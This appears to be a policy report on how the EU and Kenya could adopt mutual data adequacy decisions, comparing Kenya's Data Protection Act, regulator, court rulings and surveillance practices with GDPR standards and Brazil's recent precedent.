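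### Keeping projects alive after the grant

A speech model or a farm advice service costs money for as long as people use it. In the 64-chip example, each chip costs about $27,000 a year to own and run. A startup that has had free computing for six months may suddenly face a bill of that size just when it has its first regular users. Indian startups already have a similar problem. Kate told Singh that they often promise customers fixed prices for long periods and cannot easily absorb a jump in computing costs. A seven-day limit on leases also creates risks for fine-tuning runs.

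Data projects are vulnerable too. The Gates Foundation paid for all of AfriVoices-KE. Its creators say they will keep updating it, but the remaining Dholuo transcripts will need funding.

The facility's application form could require any team planning a public service to name who will pay for it after the free hours end, whether that is a county government, a seed company or the users. The facility could also reduce support gradually, for example by covering all of a service's computing in the first year, half in the second and none in the third. Some services would still close, and those with few users should. A year after each grant ends, staff could check whether the service still works by phoning it and asking a question in Kikuyu.

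## Adopting the two data adequacy decisions

Personal data can flow freely in both directions only after the European Commission adopts a decision on Kenya and Kenya's Data Commissioner adopts one on the EU. Neither decision existed when the technical talks closed, and by early December 2026 neither side appeared to have published a draft. The EU took just under five months to move from draft to adoption for Brazil, the most recent country to complete its procedure. At that pace, the EU could adopt a decision on Kenya in spring 2027 at the earliest, and summer is more likely.

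The EU and Kenya need not adopt their decisions at the same time. The EU recognised South Korea's data protection as adequate in December 2021, but South Korea recognised the EU's only on 16 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union-Korea mutual data equivalence recognition agreement for personal data transfers*. If Kenya's decision similarly came later than the EU's, a Nairobi call centre could receive German customer records freely while a Kenyan bank would still need another legal basis to send records to Frankfurt.

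### The EU procedure

Article 45 of the GDPR gives the Commission the power to adopt the EU's decision, and the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out four steps for doing so. The Commission controls the first and last steps, and only the member states can block the decision during the middle two.

| Step | Who acts | Can it block the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft decision | European Commission | Yes, by never issuing a draft |
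| Opinion | European Data Protection Board | No |
| Vote | Committee of member states | Yes |
| Adoption | European Commission | This step makes the decision law |
| Scrutiny, at any time | European Parliament and Council | No, but they can ask the Commission to change or withdraw it |

The draft describes the other country's legal system in detail, including what its police and intelligence services may do with personal data. It also sets the decision's scope, which can be a whole country, one territory or particular sectors. The Commission's decision on Canada covers only commercial organisations. Brazil got the widest scope available, covering companies and public bodies, according to the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath and Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior* (2026). Kenyan officials should check the scope of their own draft first, because a decision limited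 to companies would leave out public universities and hospitals.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, then gives its opinion. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the Board's opinion as non-binding in an article on the United Kingdom's adequacy. A harsh opinion can still give sceptical governments a reason to vote against the decision and provide arguments to anyone who later challenges it in court.

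The committee votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If it approves the draft, the Commission adopts it. If a qualified majority votes against the draft, the Commission must amend it or take it to an appeal committee. If neither side reaches a qualified majority, the Commission can usually adopt the draft unless more than half of the member states oppose it.

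A decision on Kenya would not need approval from the European Parliament and the Council, although Privacy Laws & Business wrote that it would. Either can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers under the GDPR. The Commission must then reconsider, but it may keep the decision as it is. In May 2023 Parliament urged the Commission not to adopt its draft decision on the United States, and the Commission adopted the decision two months later.

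It will be easy to tell when the EU has finished. According to the legal publisher Chambers, Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to list the countries it considers adequate, and those it no longer does, in the EU's Official Journal and on its website. Before that, the first real sign of progress will be a published draft rather than another statement that the talks went well.

### How Kenya recognises the EU

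Kenya's procedure is much shorter, because one official makes the decision. Regulation 44 in Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* lets organisations send personal data to a country once the Data Commissioner has decided that the country "ensures an adequate level of protection". The regulation doesn't provide for an outside opinion or a vote, and it sets no deadline. The ministry officials who led Kenya's delegation in November can encourage the Commissioner to act but can't sign the decision.

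Kassait's six-year term as Data Commissioner ended in November, and on 2 December the National Assembly approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei as the successor, according to KBC's *MPs approve Lydia Chelagat’s appointment as Data Commissioner*. Sitienei had been head of legal services at Kenya's communications regulator. At her vetting she promised stronger enforcement, better investigations and more public education. KBC's report did not mention the EU decision. A Data Commissioner serves a single six-year term, so Sitienei could still be in office when the first four-year review of an EU decision falls due.

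Kenyan law gives the Commissioner few criteria. Section 48 of the *Data Protection Act*, as published by Kenya Law, refers only to countries with "commensurate data protection laws". The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's guidance note on transfers has no test for judging a whole country. KICTANet's *NADPA*, a commentary from a Kenyan technology policy network, suggested looking at a country's regulations and at whether its regulator has the capacity and independence to enforce them. The EU is likely to meet whichever of these criteria the Commissioner applies, since Kenya modelled much of its Act on the GDPR.

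The guidance note is also only a draft. The ODPC consulted on it from 15 April to 15 May 2026, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner closes consultation on draft guidance* shows no final version. The Commissioner can recognise the EU without it, because the power comes from the regulations, but finishing it first would make the decision easier to defend, because the Commissioner would have applied published criteria.

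Kenya's decision is more likely to be flawed in its form. The regulations do not require written reasons, and they provide only that the Commissioner "may" publish a list of adequate countries. In theory, Kenya could recognise the EU as adequate without publishing anything a company could show its lawyers. The Commissioner should publish a signed decision with its scope, exceptions and review date. A short public consultation would also be worth the delay, because Kenya's constitution makes public participation a principle of government and Kenyan courts have struck down official measures that lacked it.

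Brazil's decision on the EU is a useful model. According to the law firm Kennedys, the decision covers the EU's member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and the EU's own institutions. It excludes transfers made only for public safety, defence, state security or criminal investigation, and it requires a reassessment within four years.

Kenya could have difficulty covering the EU institutions in its decision, as Brazil did. Kenya's regulations allow the Commissioner to recognise a "relevant international organisation", which they define as one that carries out law enforcement functions. This definition fits Europol, the EU's police agency, better than the European Commission. Naming the 30 countries individually would avoid the problem for nearly all business transfers, and the Cabinet Secretary could correct the definition later.

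Kenya could instead sign a reciprocal data protection agreement with the EU. Under regulation 42, such an agreement is enough for Kenya to treat the other side as having appropriate safeguards. But the two sides have said they will adopt adequacy decisions, and the legal basis for an agreement is less clear. The draft guidance cites section 49(3) of the Act as the source of the ODPC's power to approve such agreements, but that section only lets the Commissioner prohibit transfers, suspend them or attach conditions.

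Recognising the EU would not remove every restriction on data leaving Kenya. Section 49 of the Act requires consent before sensitive data, such as health records, go abroad, and a regulation can't override an Act. The rules that require certain public and health data, or a copy of them, to stay on servers in Kenya would also remain.

### How long Brazil's decisions took

Brazil is the best recent guide to timing because it also sought mutual adequacy decisions with the EU. The dates come from the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), Cesar's *ANPD Begins Deliberative Process On Adequacy Between Brazil And The European Union* (2026), and Digby, Freitas and Eskudlark's *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil*. The date the EU decision took effect comes from Digital Policy Alert.

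| Date | Event | Days since the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Commission starts the procedure and asks the Board for its opinion | 0 |
| 4 November 2025 | Board adopts its opinion | 60 |
| 20 January 2026 | Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, begins voting on its own decision | 137 |
| 26 January 2026 | Commission adopts its decision, after member states have approved it | 143 |
| 27 January 2026 | ANPD adopts its decision, and both sides announce them | 144 |
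| 28 January 2026 | EU decision takes effect | 145 |

The Board's opinion was favourable. It found Brazil's data protection law closely aligned with the GDPR, then listed points for the Commission to explain better in the final text or to watch afterwards. Some concerned ordinary business:

- Impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks of a project before it starts. The GDPR requires them for high-risk uses of data. In Brazil the law only lets the regulator ask for one, although the regulator's own guidance recommends them. The Board wanted the Commission to check that organisations really carry them out.
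- Trade secrets. Brazilian companies can sometimes withhold information from individuals or the regulator by citing "commercial and industrial secrecy". The Board wanted the Commission to monitor how often this weakens people's rights.
- Onward transfers, which occur when a Brazilian recipient sends European data to a third country. The Board asked whether companies could use the law's exceptions only when no safer method was available, and whether people would be told about the risks.

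The Board's longest questions were about the state's use of data. Brazil's law does not apply to data that authorities use exclusively for public safety, defence, state security or criminal investigation, although the Supreme Court has extended parts of it to criminal investigations. The Board asked the Commission to explain what the regulator could do if the police broke the rules. It also asked about the role of public prosecutors, who help to oversee the police but can obtain some data on suspects without a judge's permission.

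The Board noted that Brazil's intelligence system includes 48 agencies, among them the ministries of science and agriculture. It asked the Commission to confirm that these bodies must follow the ordinary law unless they are working for the intelligence agency on security matters. It also asked whether Brazil had agreements to share intelligence with other countries, since such agreements could take European data outside the protections the Commission had assessed.

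None of these main requests required Brazil to change a law, which helps explain how the Commission could adopt the decision only 83 days later. Kenya is likely to face similar questions, because its Act also exempts processing necessary for national security. If the Board asked for new legislation, the timetable would depend on Kenya's parliament.

### What the same pace would mean for Kenya

The 143 days are counted from the draft's publication, not from the end of the talks. If the Commission published a draft on 15 December 2026, the same pace would lead to adoption on 7 May 2027. A draft published on 1 March 2027 would lead to adoption on 22 July.

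Two earlier cases show how long adoption can take after talks end. The EU and Japan announced the end of their talks on 17 July 2018, and the Commission adopted its decision 190 days later, on 23 January 2019. For South Korea, the interval was 262 days, from 30 March to 17 December 2021. The Kenyan talks ended on 16 November 2026, so the same intervals would put adoption on 25 May or 5 August 2027. Two cases are only a rough guide, but a better one than the official forecasts, which have been too optimistic. Kassait, for example, once hoped for a decision by the middle of 2025.

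Kenya has some advantages over Brazil. Its laws are in English, which saves translation, and the Commission can reuse the structure of a decision it wrote less than a year ago. The ODPC could also save time by publishing its enforcement decisions and internal rules now, since the Board assessed Brazil using the Commission's draft and documents on official Brazilian websites.

Kenya's adequacy decision could also be delayed because it would be the EU's first for an African country, and the Board and the member states may examine it with extra care. Kenya also holds a general election on 10 August 2027. Article 45 requires the Commission to consider the rule of law and human rights as well as data protection law, so a dispute over surveillance or an internet shutdown during the campaign would give member states a reason to wait. The Commission would therefore do well to publish its draft by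 early March.

Kenya's own decision should not cause delay. Brazil's regulator began its vote six days before the Commission acted, which suggests that the two sides coordinated their dates. The Data Commissioner could prepare Kenya's text while the Board studies the EU's draft, and sign it in the week the Commission adopts its decision. Signing earlier would help Kenyan organisations that send data to Europe, but Kenya would give up whatever small leverage it has from acting together with the EU.

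### Review and withdrawal

After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must monitor the country it covers and review the decision at least every four years. The Board's opinion on Brazil cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the Commission must check sooner if evidence casts doubt on the original finding.

If protection has deteriorated, the Commission can amend, suspend or repeal the decision, normally after another vote of the member states. In urgent cases it can act first and hold the vote later. It must also start talks with the country to fix the problem. Repeal is not retroactive, so transfers made while the decision was valid remain lawful.

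The Commission can also give a decision an expiry date. Its renewed decisions on the United Kingdom run out on 27 December 2031 unless it extends them, according to EU Reporter. An ordinary decision stays in force until someone acts to end it, but one with an expiry date can lapse because officials are slow or governments disagree. Kenya should resist an expiry date if the Commission proposes one, since companies would hesitate to build a five-year outsourcing business on a permission that might end after four years.

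The South Korean review is an example of a routine check. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) concluded that South Korea still protected European data adequately and that the two systems had grown closer, partly because South Korea had strengthened individuals' rights. The Commission recommended stronger safeguards in some areas, particularly transfers to third countries and enforcement, but South Korea kept its adequacy status. According to the Commission's figure, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU–Korea data pact supports €150b trade, but gaps in safeguards flagged*, the data flows support more than €150 billion in trade a year, which gives the Commission a strong reason to prefer recommendations to suspension.

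The review came about four years and seven months after the original decision, so the four-year interval does not seem to be strictly followed. Its recommendations are still relevant to Kenya. The Board had also raised onward transfers in Brazil's case, and Kenya's new Data Commissioner has promised more on enforcement than on any other subject. If Sitienei keeps good records of investigations and penalties from the start, Kenya will have evidence to present at its first review.

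Kenya's regulations do not provide for periodic review of the Commissioner's adequacy decisions. The Commissioner can suspend or prohibit transfers to protect people's rights, and people affected by administrative action can appeal to the High Court. These safeguards would probably suffice in an emergency, but a fixed review date in the decision would prompt the ODPC to examine European practice before something went wrong.

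### Annulment by the EU courts

The courts have been a much greater threat to adequacy decisions than the Commission's reviews have. They have struck down two arrangements with the United States, both after complaints by Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy lawyer, about Facebook's transfers of his data.

The first was Safe Harbor, under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles. It had been in place for 15 years when the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision in October 2015. The judges objected that American authorities could gain general access to the content of Europeans' communications and that Europeans had no legal remedy. The Commission had also never properly established that the United States gave essentially equivalent protection.

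Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016 and added safeguards, including an ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance. The Court annulled that decision too, in July 2020. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence services. The ruling had no transition period, so companies that had relied on Privacy Shield alone immediately lost their legal basis for sending data to the United States.

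A third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, has been more durable so far. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe in September 2025. Arthur Cox's *Data Transfers In 2025* (2026) counted the ruling among the year's main developments. The Framework's new limits on surveillance and special court for complaints show that negotiators can sometimes fix what judges have found wrong.

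A decision on Kenya could reach the Court by the same route. A German customer might complain to a German data protection authority that Kenyan intelligence officers could read the records held by a Nairobi call centre. The authority could not set aside the Commission's decision, but it could bring the matter before a German court, which would ask the Court of Justice whether the decision was valid. Even if Kenya's data protection law were excellent, the Court could find the decision invalid because of what another Kenyan law allowed the security services to do.

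Two Kenyan lawyers warned of this in 2023, in Nation's *Privacy Shield shadow looms over Kenya-Europe data deal*. The danger is probably smaller for Kenya than for the United States, where the largest internet companies hold data on most Europeans and campaigners have a strong reason to sue, but the legal test is the same. The Commission would protect Kenyan companies best if its draft dealt thoroughly with the Kenyan security services' access to data, even if that takes a few more weeks.

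## Judging Kenya's data protection by the EU standard

Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people much the same rights against companies as the GDPR does, and Kenyan courts have enforced them against large organisations. The Act is weakest on the state's use of data. It exempts processing necessary for "national security or public interest", and investigators have reported that security agencies obtained phone records with little court oversight. The Data Commissioner is fairly independent but can impose only small fines and has lost several cases on procedure.

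### What essential equivalence requires

Essential equivalence allows Kenya to protect data by different means from the EU's, but the Court of Justice held in its Safe Harbor ruling that those means must work in practice. A country would therefore fail the test if it had a good law but didn't enforce it, or if it regulated companies strictly but gave its intelligence services unlimited access to personal data.

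Article 45 of the GDPR tells the Commission what to examine. Applied to Kenya, it comes down to six questions:

- Do the rules for organisations that use personal data cover the same ground as the GDPR's?
- Can people, including Europeans, see, correct and delete data about themselves?
- Is the regulator independent and able to do its job?
- Can people get a remedy when someone breaks the rules?
- What limits the access of the police, intelligence services and other authorities?
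- Does the protection continue when a Kenyan company sends European data to a third country?

The European Data Protection Board judges state access to personal data against four guarantees that it derives from European court rulings. The law must be clear and public, access must be necessary and proportionate, an independent body must oversee it, and people must have an effective remedy.

The Commission had not published its own assessment of Kenya when the talks closed. In 2024 Kassait told Privacy Laws & Business that the two sides were looking for gaps in Kenya's rules and that there were few areas to examine. The end of the talks suggests that the Commission believes it can defend a favourable decision, but doesn't show how it dealt with the most difficult issues.

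### The Act's rules for companies

Section 25 of the Act contains most of the GDPR's basic principles. Organisations must use data lawfully and for a stated purpose, collect no more than they need, keep data accurate and delete them when the purpose ends. The table compares some of the more detailed rules in Kenya Law's text of the Act with those in the GDPR.

| Subject | Kenya's Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
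| Local organisations covered | Those established in Kenya that process data "while in Kenya" (s. 4) | Those established in the EU, wherever the processing happens |
| Public bodies | May process data if necessary for "any task carried out by a public authority" (s. 30) | Need a public-interest task or official authority with a basis in law |
| Impact assessments | Compulsory for high-risk uses, with a report 60 days beforehand (s. 31) | Compulsory for high-risk uses, but the regulator sees only the most worrying |
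| Data breaches | Report within 72 hours if there is a real risk of harm (s. 43) | Report within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely |
| Data protection officer | Optional (s. 24) | Compulsory for public bodies and some companies |
| Maximum fine | 5 million shillings or 1% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower (s. 63) | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Act's best feature for an adequacy decision may be that it protects people regardless of nationality. A German customer whose records are in a Nairobi call centre has the same rights as a Kenyan. The Act's phrase "while in Kenya" leaves a possible gap, because a Kenyan company that kept European data on a server elsewhere could argue that the Act didn't apply. That argument would be weak if the company's staff in Nairobi used the data, but the Data Commissioner could still rule it out in published guidance.

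People can ask what data an organisation holds about them, object to how it uses the data and have errors corrected (s. 26). They can demand that it delete data that are irrelevant, excessive or unlawfully obtained (s. 40), and they can move their data to another provider, normally within 30 days (s. 38). They can also challenge decisions that a computer makes alone (s. 35).

Some Kenyan rules are stricter than the EU's. Many organisations must register with the ODPC before they handle personal data, and by January 2026 it had issued certificates to more than 15,000, according to allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* (2026). Because its impact assessments are compulsory, Kenya should also avoid one of the Board's criticisms of Brazil.

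Kenya and the GDPR define sensitive data differently, which could affect Europeans. Kenya's list includes property details and the names of relatives, which the GDPR's does not. But it omits trade union membership, and it covers political opinions only if they count as "conscience" or "belief". A Nairobi firm that managed a German union's membership list would hold data that get special protection in the EU but perhaps not in Kenya. Kenya could easily fix this, because section 47 lets the Data Commissioner add categories without going to parliament. Japan closed a similar gap with supplementary rules for data from the EU.

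The rules on sending data out of Kenya need more work. Section 48 lists three grounds for a transfer with neither "and" nor "or" between them, and the first two are almost identical. The third includes transfers necessary for "any matter of public interest", while the GDPR's equivalent exception requires important reasons of public interest. In a 2025 judgment on the company Worldcoin, the High Court read section 48 as prohibiting transfers unless the Commissioner had found the destination adequate, which is much stricter than its wording.

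A call centre that wants to store German records with an American cloud company would struggle to tell which reading to follow. Such transfers will be common. In an exit interview reported in allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026), the Commissioner complained that Kenya's reliance on foreign infrastructure weakened its position in negotiations with technology companies. Japan's supplementary rules also covered onward transfers, and Kenya could copy that approach.

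### The exemption for national security and public interest

Section 51 exempts processing from the Act if it is "necessary for national security or public interest". Even an exempt intelligence agency must still process data lawfully, collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and store it securely. But the people whose data is processed apparently lose the Act's other protections, including the right to see their data and to complain to the Commissioner.

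An exemption for national security alone would probably not stop an adequacy decision, since Brazil got one despite a similar exemption. "Public interest" is much broader, and a health ministry, a tax office or a county government could invoke it for ordinary work. The GDPR also allows governments to restrict people's rights for public purposes, but Article 23 requires a specific law that respects the essence of those rights and goes no further than necessary.

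Kenya's best reply is that the Act is subject to the constitution. Article 31 protects privacy, and Article 24 allows limits on rights only if they are reasonable and justifiable in a democratic society. A court could therefore rule that a ministry's convenience is not a public interest. But the ministry makes the first decision, and a person who never learns about it can't sue.

Two other provisions could widen the exemption. Section 51 also exempts any disclosure that another written law requires, so parliament can exempt new disclosures of personal data without amending the Act. Section 54 lets the Data Commissioner create more exemptions. The Commission should ask Kenya for a list of every law and regulation that now relies on these provisions.

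### How independent the Data Commissioner is

The Act requires the Commissioner to act independently (s. 8). The term can't be renewed (s. 7), so the Commissioner can't win reappointment by pleasing the government. When the post is vacant, the Public Service Commission advertises it, interviews candidates openly and sends the President three names in order of merit. The President nominates one of them, not necessarily the first, and the National Assembly must approve the nominee. This procedure is transparent, as the GDPR requires, and involves more outside scrutiny than some EU countries provide.

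Lydia Chelagat Sitienei's selection broadly followed this procedure. The Public Service Commission received 152 applications and shortlisted 13 people, according to Pulse Kenya's *MCK CEO among 13 Kenyans shortlisted for Data Commissioner job* (2026). The commission published the shortlist on 29 September and gave the public only until 1 October to send information about the candidates. The government announced Sitienei's nomination on 9 November, according to The Standard's *Ruto nominates Lydia Chelagat as new Data Commissioner* (2026), and the Assembly approved it about three weeks later.

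MPs asked Sitienei about conflicts of interest because she came from the Communications Authority, which regulates phone companies, and she will now supervise how those companies handle subscribers' data. She said she knew of no actual conflict and would withdraw from any case that raised one, according to Kahawatungu's *Data Commissioner nominee Lydia Sitienei pledges tougher enforcement to protect personal information*. The committee had received two submissions from the public, both in her favour, which is thin scrutiny for a post with so much power over business and government.

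In July 2020 the Public Service Commission cancelled its recruitment of the first data commissioner and started again after a lawyer, Adrian Kamotho, challenged the transparency of the process in court, according to Business Daily's *PSC shortlists 12 candidates for data commissioner post* (2020). President Uhuru Kenyatta then appointed Kassait, who served the full term even though Ruto replaced Kenyatta in 2022, which is better evidence of independence than anything in the Act.

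The rules on removal are weaker. Anyone can ask the Public Service Commission to remove the Commissioner for reasons that include incompetence and gross misconduct (ss. 11–12). The Commissioner must get written reasons and a chance to reply. If the Public Service Commission upholds the complaint, it makes a recommendation to the Cabinet Secretary for ICT, but the Act doesn't specify who takes the final decision or require parliament or a court to agree. Under the GDPR, a government may dismiss a regulator only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for ending a data protection supervisor's term early.

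The ODPC's funding may also weaken its independence, though less obviously. The office depends on what the National Assembly allocates, plus grants and donations (s. 67). It sends its budget estimates to the Cabinet Secretary, who presents them to parliament. The Commissioner must also consult the Cabinet Secretary about creating new departments. The ministry may use this influence well. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) called its support for the ODPC "vital" while urging the government to fund the office adequately. But the ministry and its agencies also hold personal data, and the ODPC may hesitate to investigate the ministry that handles its budget estimates.

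A 2025 draft amendment bill would reduce the ministry's influence over the ODPC. *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019* (Gichana, 2025) described a concern that the ODPC was too close to the ministry and the security agencies. The bill would remove a provision that lets the ODPC collaborate with "national security organs", and would limit the minister's role in the ODPC's internal structure and in making regulations and exemptions. Vellum's *Kenya's Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC's 2025–2029 Strategy* reported that the draft had gone to the National Assembly, but Kenya Law's current text of the Act still contains the provision on security organs.

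### Many complaints, few fines

By January 2026 the ODPC had received 9,061 complaints and issued 357 determinations, its formal rulings. It had also issued 134 enforcement notices, 184 compensation orders and only 20 penalty notices, and settled 84 cases through mediation or similar means, according to allAfrica. By November it had received more than 13,000 complaints and issued 459 determinations, Kenyan Digest reported in *High Court Questions ODPC Power to Award Compensation, Sets Aside KSh1.25m Award*.

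That is about one determination for every 28 complaints. The ratio overstates the problem, because staff reject complaints outside the office's remit before any determination, and others may end informally. Still, complaints were arriving at roughly 400 a month in 2026, and the office completed only about 100 determinations between the two counts. Sitienei has promised to publish determinations. A yearly table of how every complaint ended would be at least as useful to the Commission, which could then tell weak complaints from neglected ones.

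The fines are too small to worry a large company. The Commissioner can fine a business at most 1% of its turnover or 5 million shillings (about $38,600), whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion shillings, the maximum is 0.01% of turnover. The Commissioner can do more damage by cancelling a company's registration or suspending its transfers abroad. People who ignore an enforcement notice also risk up to two years in prison, which European regulators normally can't threaten, but prosecution requires a criminal court and a much higher standard of proof.

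The ODPC has used compensation orders as its main financial enforcement tool. In 2025 it ordered organisations to pay more than 30 million shillings, according to *Ferdinand Omanyala Among Those Awarded Millions Over Privacy Breaches* (Olage, 2026). Individual awards have included 50,000 shillings against an investment bank and 900,000 against a lender, and some were larger.

A ruling in November 2026 put the ODPC's power to award compensation in doubt. The ODPC had ordered Nutrihealth, a Nairobi clinic, to pay 1.25 million shillings over its use of CCTV. Justice Francis Andayi set the award aside because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge added that the Act lets the Commissioner issue fines and correction orders but does not expressly let the Commissioner decide compensation. According to the judge, that power comes only from a regulation, which may go further than parliament allowed.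 The order about the camera stands, and the complaint returns to the ODPC in January 2027, according to *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026).

Andayi left the regulation and earlier awards in place. Another High Court judge, Bahati Mwamuye, had held that the ODPC does not usurp the court's role and offers a constitutional way to enforce privacy, Nation reported. Even if later judges agree with Andayi, Kenya could still pass the EU test. Under the GDPR, people claim compensation through the courts, and section 65 of Kenya's Act would still entitle victims to damages. The High Court can award more than the Commissioner can fine. In May 2026 it ordered Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, to pay 9.9 million shillings over a customer data breach, according to Techweez's *Safaricom Ordered to Pay KES 9.9 Million Over Customer Data Breach*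 (2026). But going to court costs much more than complaining to the ODPC, which people can do orally.

Some of the ODPC's other defeats were avoidable. The Act requires it to finish each complaint within 90 days, and in May 2023 the High Court held that a decision it issued after the deadline was void (Kenya Law, 2023). A person with a good case can therefore lose a favourable decision because the regulator was slow. In a separate case, described in CM Advocates' *Legal Boundaries of Data Commissioner's Enforcement Powers*, the court found that the ODPC should have let a company see and dispute the report of a site visit. There was also no evidence that the ODPC had tried mediation first, as its regulations require.

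These rulings are good evidence that Kenyan courts control the regulator, which the EU also wants, but they force complainants to start again. Andayi doubted that the same Commissioner could fairly investigate, prosecute and decide a case. Sitienei could reduce that problem by giving investigations to one team and decisions to another. The ODPC's new strategy creates a senior deputy commissioner, who might lead one of the teams.

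### The Worldcoin ruling

Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings in return for iris scans. The High Court's judgment on the scheme, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), published by Kenya Law, is the most thorough test so far of Kenya's data protection remedies.

The ODPC noticed the problem early and in June 2022 told the companies behind Worldcoin to restrict their processing, but they carried on. It issued another notice in May 2023 and cancelled their registration that September, according to Kenya Law. Meanwhile the Katiba Institute, which campaigns on constitutional rights, and four other organisations had sued the ODPC and other public bodies along with the companies.

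Worldcoin's lawyers argued that the organisations should first have complained to the ODPC. Justice Aburili rejected this because section 56 allows complaints only from the people whose data are at stake, so the organisations had no remedy there to exhaust. The GDPR lets suitable non-profit bodies bring complaints on people's behalf. Kenya's constitution partly makes up for the lack of such a provision in the Act by allowing organisations to sue in the public interest.

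The judge then found that some of the companies had not registered, none had done a proper impact assessment, and they had sent data abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions. Users' consent was invalid because the payment had induced it and the explanations were vague. In some cases Worldcoin's agents had accepted the terms on users' behalf. On 5 May 2025 the court banned further collection on that basis and ordered the companies to destroy the data within seven days, under the Commissioner's supervision.

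Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans' Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026) reports that on 20 January 2026, after an audit, the ODPC confirmed that the data had been deleted. The companies may have deleted the data earlier, but a person who visited an Orb in July 2023 waited two and a half years for official confirmation. Worldcoin has said it would like to return to Kenya under a revised arrangement.

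The case is strong evidence of the quality of Kenya's courts. The judge applied the Act to foreign companies, cited EU case law on consent and issued an order that the regulator could check. But enforcement was slow. The judgment came about 20 months after the application, and the regulator's instructions had little effect until the government suspended Worldcoin's operations in August 2023.

### The US health data case

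The courts acted much faster on a government agreement. On 4 December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health deal worth about $2.5 billion. The Consumers Federation of Kenya challenged it, and a week after the signing Mwamuye suspended the parts that allowed the transfer of medical and other sensitive health data.

Kenyan officials maintained that Kenyan law would govern the data and that they would share only aggregated or anonymous information. Whether that information would be personal data depends on what they meant by "anonymous". A count of malaria cases in each county isn't personal data, but a file with one row per patient and a code in place of each name usually is, because someone who holds the key can identify the patients. If the shared data were personal, Kenya's consent rule for sending sensitive data abroad would apply, and officials could hardly get consent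 from everyone in a national health database.

Mwamuye's temporary order did not settle these questions, but it shows that a private organisation can stop the government from sending data abroad before any harm occurs, which is an important part of an effective remedy. How much the order should count in Kenya's favour depends on the final judgment and on whether officials obey it.

The agreement also matters for European data because the Board could ask, as it did with Brazil, whether Kenya's agreements let foreign governments obtain data that came from Europe. For example, a Kenyan hospital taking part in a European drug trial might hold such data. Kenya could answer most of the question by publishing its data-sharing agreements in full.

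### Police, intelligence and tax officials

Kenyan law requires a court's permission for many kinds of surveillance. Under the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, investigators must apply to a court before they intercept messages or collect real-time records of who is contacting whom. Counter-terrorism law is looser. Section 36A of the Prevention of Terrorism Act lets national security organs intercept communications to detect and disrupt terrorism, under procedures that a minister sets. The High Court upheld this power in 2015, accepting that the threat of terrorism justified the limit on privacy.

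There is considerable evidence that practice has been worse than the law. *Track, Capture, Kill* (2017), by the campaign group Privacy International, drew partly on interviews with security officers and reported that intelligence agents had direct access to Kenya's phone networks. In October 2024 the journalists Namir Shabibi and Claire Lauterbach reported that Safaricom had given security agencies almost unrestricted access to customers' call and location records. Safaricom denied this and said it released data only when the law required it. In 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found commercial spyware on the phones of two Kenyan filmmakers and concluded that someone had installed it while the police had the phones.

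None of these cases involved customer records from Europe, and accounts of the first two rely heavily on unnamed sources. The Commission should still take them seriously, because essential equivalence depends on what officials do as well as on what the law permits. If intelligence agents can connect directly to a phone network, no judge or company employee sees each request, so nobody outside the agency can refuse an unlawful one.

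The cybercrime amendments that Ruto signed on 15 October 2025 (Mzalendo, *The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Bill*, 2024) caused a bigger public argument. They let a government committee order blocks on websites that promote crime, terrorism or religious extremism, and they widened the offence of cyber harassment. The government defended them as protection against terrorism, child abuse and online fraud. Critics feared that officials would use them to silence opponents. A week after the signing, the High Court suspended part of the harassment offence until it could hear the case in full.

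These amendments concern speech more than access to data, so they matter less for adequacy than the older surveillance powers. Member states could still raise them before voting.

A private member's bill could do more direct harm. It would require internet providers to meter each customer's use and assign each customer a unique identifier, according to Mwakilishi's *Kenya's Digital Privacy Under Threat* (2025). Metering could help customers check their bills, but Amnesty International Kenya's *Technology and Human Rights Quarterly Digest* (2025) argued that the bill uses consumer protection as a cover for surveillance. Providers already need some way to charge customers, so the main questions are how long they would keep detailed records and who could demand them. The bill had only reached its first reading in July 2026, according to Mzalendo's *The Kenya Information and Communications (Amendment)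 Bill* (2025).

Kenya's institutions have also resisted some attempts to widen state access to personal data. In 2025 the Kenya Revenue Authority sought unrestricted access to customers' data to enforce tax law. A parliamentary committee rejected the proposal as a violation of the right to privacy and found the authority's existing powers sufficient, according to allAfrica's *National Assembly Passes Finance Bill 2025*. The Assembly then passed the Finance Bill without the proposal.

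The High Court reached a similar result on phones. In July 2025 it declared unconstitutional a requirement that people disclose their phones' IMEI numbers, which identify individual handsets, to the tax authority. One issue was whether the requirement was lawful without guidelines on how officials would use the numbers (Kenya Law, 2025).

Parliament and the courts could intervene in both cases because the proposals were public. Secret access is harder to challenge. Kenya could address this by requiring an independent body to inspect interception records and by publishing yearly figures on how often agencies ask phone companies for data and how often judges approve the requests. Phone companies could publish their own figures as a check.

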